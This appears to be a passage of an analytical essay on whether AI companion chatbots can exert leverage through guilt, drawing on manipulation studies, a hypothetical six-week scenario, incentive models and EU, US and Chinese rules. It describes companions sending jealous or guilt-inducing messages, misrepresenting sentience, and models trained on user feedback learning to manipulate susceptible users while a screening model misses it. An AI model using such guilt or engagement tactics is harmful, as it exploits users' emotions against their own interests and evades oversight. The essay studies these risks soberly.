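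Guilt does change how people treat each other, though messages meant to cause it have a much smaller effect than guilt people already feel. The largest relevant study of a chatbot casts doubt on the argument that guilt would give a conversational AI leverage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one option. The rest read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

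In the policy conversations, the researchers also counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt. People who received appeals to guilt were less likely to change their minds or do what Gemini urged. But the researchers did not assign these appeals at random, and Gemini may have used guilt when people were already resisting. Gemini was also arguing about policies, much like a campaigner at the door, so people had no reason to feel they were letting Gemini itself down. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship as a setting that still needs study.

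The evidence on whether users notice this pressure is also mixed. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that sometimes messaged her first. She said this might partly be the platform trying to get her to chat, but she also thought the companion might need company more than she did, and that it could feel alive only when it talked to her.

This belief is surprising in someone who has spotted the tactic. Unlike a donor to a charity, a user who decides that a chatbot's distress is a sales technique seems to have nobody left to feel guilty about. The woman still felt guilty because she separated the company from the companion, believing that the company wanted her attention but the companion needed her. Users who don't separate the two would probably stop feeling guilty once they noticed the tactic.

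All five premises are less likely to hold for a given user than any one of them. If each held independently for 80% of users, all five would hold for only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are probably related, since people who would mourn a companion chatbot are presumably more likely to feel guilty toward it. In that case, a chatbot might have a lot of leverage over a few people and almost none over everyone else, and an average across all users would hide this.

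### What a chatbot has that a poster lacks

Unlike the text of a poster, which is the same for everyone, an AI companion's replies can draw on what a user has told it. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier, which made her feel it cared.

The same memory can also be used to induce guilt. When another woman visited her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with him. One read, "I support you. What does he do for you?" Simply by being helpful, a companion builds up a list of sacrifices that a stranger couldn't cite, at little cost to the company. The woman disliked the messages but was still in the relationship when the researchers spoke to her.

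A chatbot can also time its requests well. The effect of a favour fades, so the best time to ask for something is soon after doing the favour, and the chatbot can ask in the same conversation in which it comforted someone. It can also make its appeal just as the user is about to leave.

A chatbot can appeal to a user's guilt each time they open the app, and could do so several times a day in different words. It might adapt these appeals to what has worked on that user before, but there is no good evidence that current companions do so. Users may also get used to the appeals.

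Guilt appeals seem to work better when they offer people a way to put things right, and a chatbot can offer one that takes very little effort. A charity asks for money and a lonely father asks for a visit, but a chatbot may ask for only one message. The user can send it within seconds, before the guilt fades, so there is no delay between promising to act and acting.

The chatbot also has less leverage if guilt is easy to relieve. Someone who has relieved their guilt by typing "I'm sorry, I'm here now" has less reason to do anything more demanding. To influence how people spend their money or whom they see, a chatbot would have to cause guilt that one message can't relieve.

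### Six weeks with a companion

Suppose a woman moves to a new city for work and downloads a companion app. The table covers the next six weeks and separates what researchers have documented from conjecture.

| Week | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She mentions a quarrel with her mother. Two days later the companion asks about it, and she feels that it cares. | Users report this |
| 2 | It talks her through a sleepless night before an interview for a better job, and she is grateful. | Users report similar support and gratitude |
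| 3 | She goes out with colleagues for three evenings. It sends a message asking where she is, and she feels guilty. | Users report such messages, and some report guilt about neglecting a companion. That the message causes the guilt is conjecture |
| 4 | She says goodbye. It replies, "I stayed up with you before your interview. You never told me how it went." She stays for half an hour. | Companions do object to goodbyes. That a reminder of a particular favour would keep her there, through guilt, is conjecture |
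| 5 | She turns down an invitation because she has promised to talk to it, and pays for a subscription so that they don't run out of messages. | Some users pay after using up free messages in arguments. That guilt would lead her to pay or stay at home is conjecture |
| 6 | She notices that it mentions the interview whenever she tries to leave. She is annoyed, and uses the app less. | People who read an openly needy reply say they would consider quitting. What long-term users do is conjecture |

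Most of the documented steps concern what companions say and what users feel. The argument becomes conjecture at the step where guilt changes what the woman does, and the experiments on goodbyes found no such effect.

### How this could happen without a plan

Nobody outside the companies knows where the pleas in companion apps come from. Some may be deliberate. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a message about "the love that we shared" that the user who reported it believed was meant to make users reconsider deleting their accounts. Other pleas may be imitation. Knox and colleagues suggest that language models could pick up jealousy from online forums and fiction, where it is common.

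Pleas could also come from training on users' reactions. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for longer conversations. During training, the chatbot produces many different replies to people who say goodbye. Some are pleas, and people who receive them are more likely to write back. Training then makes pleas more common. Nobody has to decide to use guilt, and the engineers may know only that conversations are getting longer.

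Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this kind of learning in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, and the models learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving normally with the rest. This happened even when only about 2% of users were susceptible. Using a second model to screen out bad conversations sometimes made the manipulation subtler and harder to detect. But the users were simulated, and the results don't show that any commercial companion learned its pleas this way.

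Later work shows that whether a model clings to users depends a lot on what the company rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to earn "love" reactions, and it became more willing to end conversations. In the most strongly trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. This happened because users tend to give "love" reactions at the end of a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one.

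Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations would probably have a different effect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looked at which messages were followed by longer conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These are only correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But they suggest which replies a chatbot might learn to give if it were rewarded for conversation length.

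Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told models to pursue goals such as keeping the dialogue going or making the user more dependent. Given such goals, DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to choose emotionally controlling strategies. A company that tells its model to increase engagement could therefore lead it to use guilt, even if the instructions never mention guilt.

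In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 general-purpose models for behaviour that encourages intimacy, dependence or needlessly long conversations. They argue that training on users' preferences can teach a model to manufacture intimacy, because people respond well to affection and flattery. But the rate at which xAI's Grok models broke the researchers' rules fell from 67.3% of checks to 13.8% within 19 months, so developers can evidently train much of this behaviour out, at least in the first reply. Violations were more common later in conversations, where a relationship would have had more time to develop.

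### Pressure without a lie

A common worry is that AI will deceive people. One could model this by assuming that people choose whatever seems best given their beliefs, so a chatbot can mislead them only by giving them false beliefs. A developer who wanted to prevent manipulation would then check whether the chatbot's statements were true.

This model does not account for the reply in week four. The woman already knew that the companion had talked to her before her interview and that she had never told it how the interview went. The reply reminds her of both facts at a moment when they make her uncomfortable, and the discomfort changes her choice.

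To include this, the model needs a term for guilt. She stays if

value of staying > value of leaving − guilt at leaving

Suppose leaving a chat is worth 5 to a user, because she needs sleep, and staying is worth 3. Without guilt, she leaves. If the chatbot's reply adds 3 points of guilt to leaving, leaving is worth only 2, so she stays and ends up with 3 instead of 5, even though all her beliefs are accurate. If the app then asks whether she is glad she stayed, she can honestly say yes, because the guilt had made leaving the worse option, so neither that question nor approval ratings would reveal the harm.

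A ban on falsehoods, which defenders of the simpler model might propose, would remove some of the worst cases, since "I need you" is false if the chatbot has no needs. But a false statement can work without creating a false belief, as it did with the man who was moved by the offer to cook but not deceived by it. Parkinson and Illingworth's diarists also reported some guilt even when they thought the blame was unfair. This counts against another possible defence of the model, that guilt itself involves a false belief that one has done wrong.

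Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation. When they told the model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained a manipulative cue. When they told it to persuade people without deceiving them or making anything up, 8.8% of its replies still contained one. Appeals to guilt were among the three most common cues.

A model of the company's incentives also has to include backlash. The average gain from a plea is

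gain = (p × R) − (q × V)

where p is the increase in the chance that the user complies, R is what compliance is worth to the company, q is the increase in the chance that the user quits for good, and V is what the user would otherwise have been worth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a plea raises the chance of a longer chat by 50 percentage points, the extra chat is worth one cent, and the user is worth $20. The plea earns half a cent on average, so it loses money if it drives away more than one user in 4,000. Because people react badly to needy replies, a company that did this calculation would have little reason to use them on ordinary goodbyes.

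When a user is already deleting their account, the company has almost nothing left to lose from that user. If keeping a user is worth $20 and a plea changes the mind of one in twenty, each plea is worth $1 on average. Blatant guilt therefore makes the most commercial sense then, though complaints could still put other people off.

The training reward also fails to penalise backlash if it covers only the current conversation. The system gets credit for the extra messages, including angry ones, and no penalty if the user leaves a week later. A reward based on whether people are still using the app after six months would discourage obvious pleas. But it could favour lines like "You never told me how it went", which few people would recognise as pressure. Complaints would then fall, even though users might feel just as guilty.

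### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban. Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. Because it lists manipulation separately from deception, it could cover a truthful guilt appeal. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Half an hour of lost sleep would hardly qualify, but months of isolation or heavy spending might, although it would be difficult to prove that guilt caused them.

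American rules are less direct. De Freitas and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission describes dark patterns as manipulative designs that obscure, subvert or impair consumers' autonomy. A truthful guilt appeal could do that. State laws have concentrated on disclosure and safety. California's 2025 companion chatbot law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. New York's law requires reminders that the companion isn't human and a similar procedure for suicidal users. Neither law, as passed, prohibits a truthful guilt appeal to an adult, and the woman in the example already knows that her companion is an AI.

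China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. They would bar providers from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. Neither provision requires a false statement, so both could cover the reply in week four.

Developers have begun to address manipulation in their own documents. Google DeepMind published results from its manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which count appeals to guilt whether or not they are true, but testing for this behaviour does not commit the company to preventing it. Huang and colleagues propose a stricter design code that rules out any tactic that prolongs a conversation or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. But informed adults can override this default by asking for role-play, as many companion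 app users have done.
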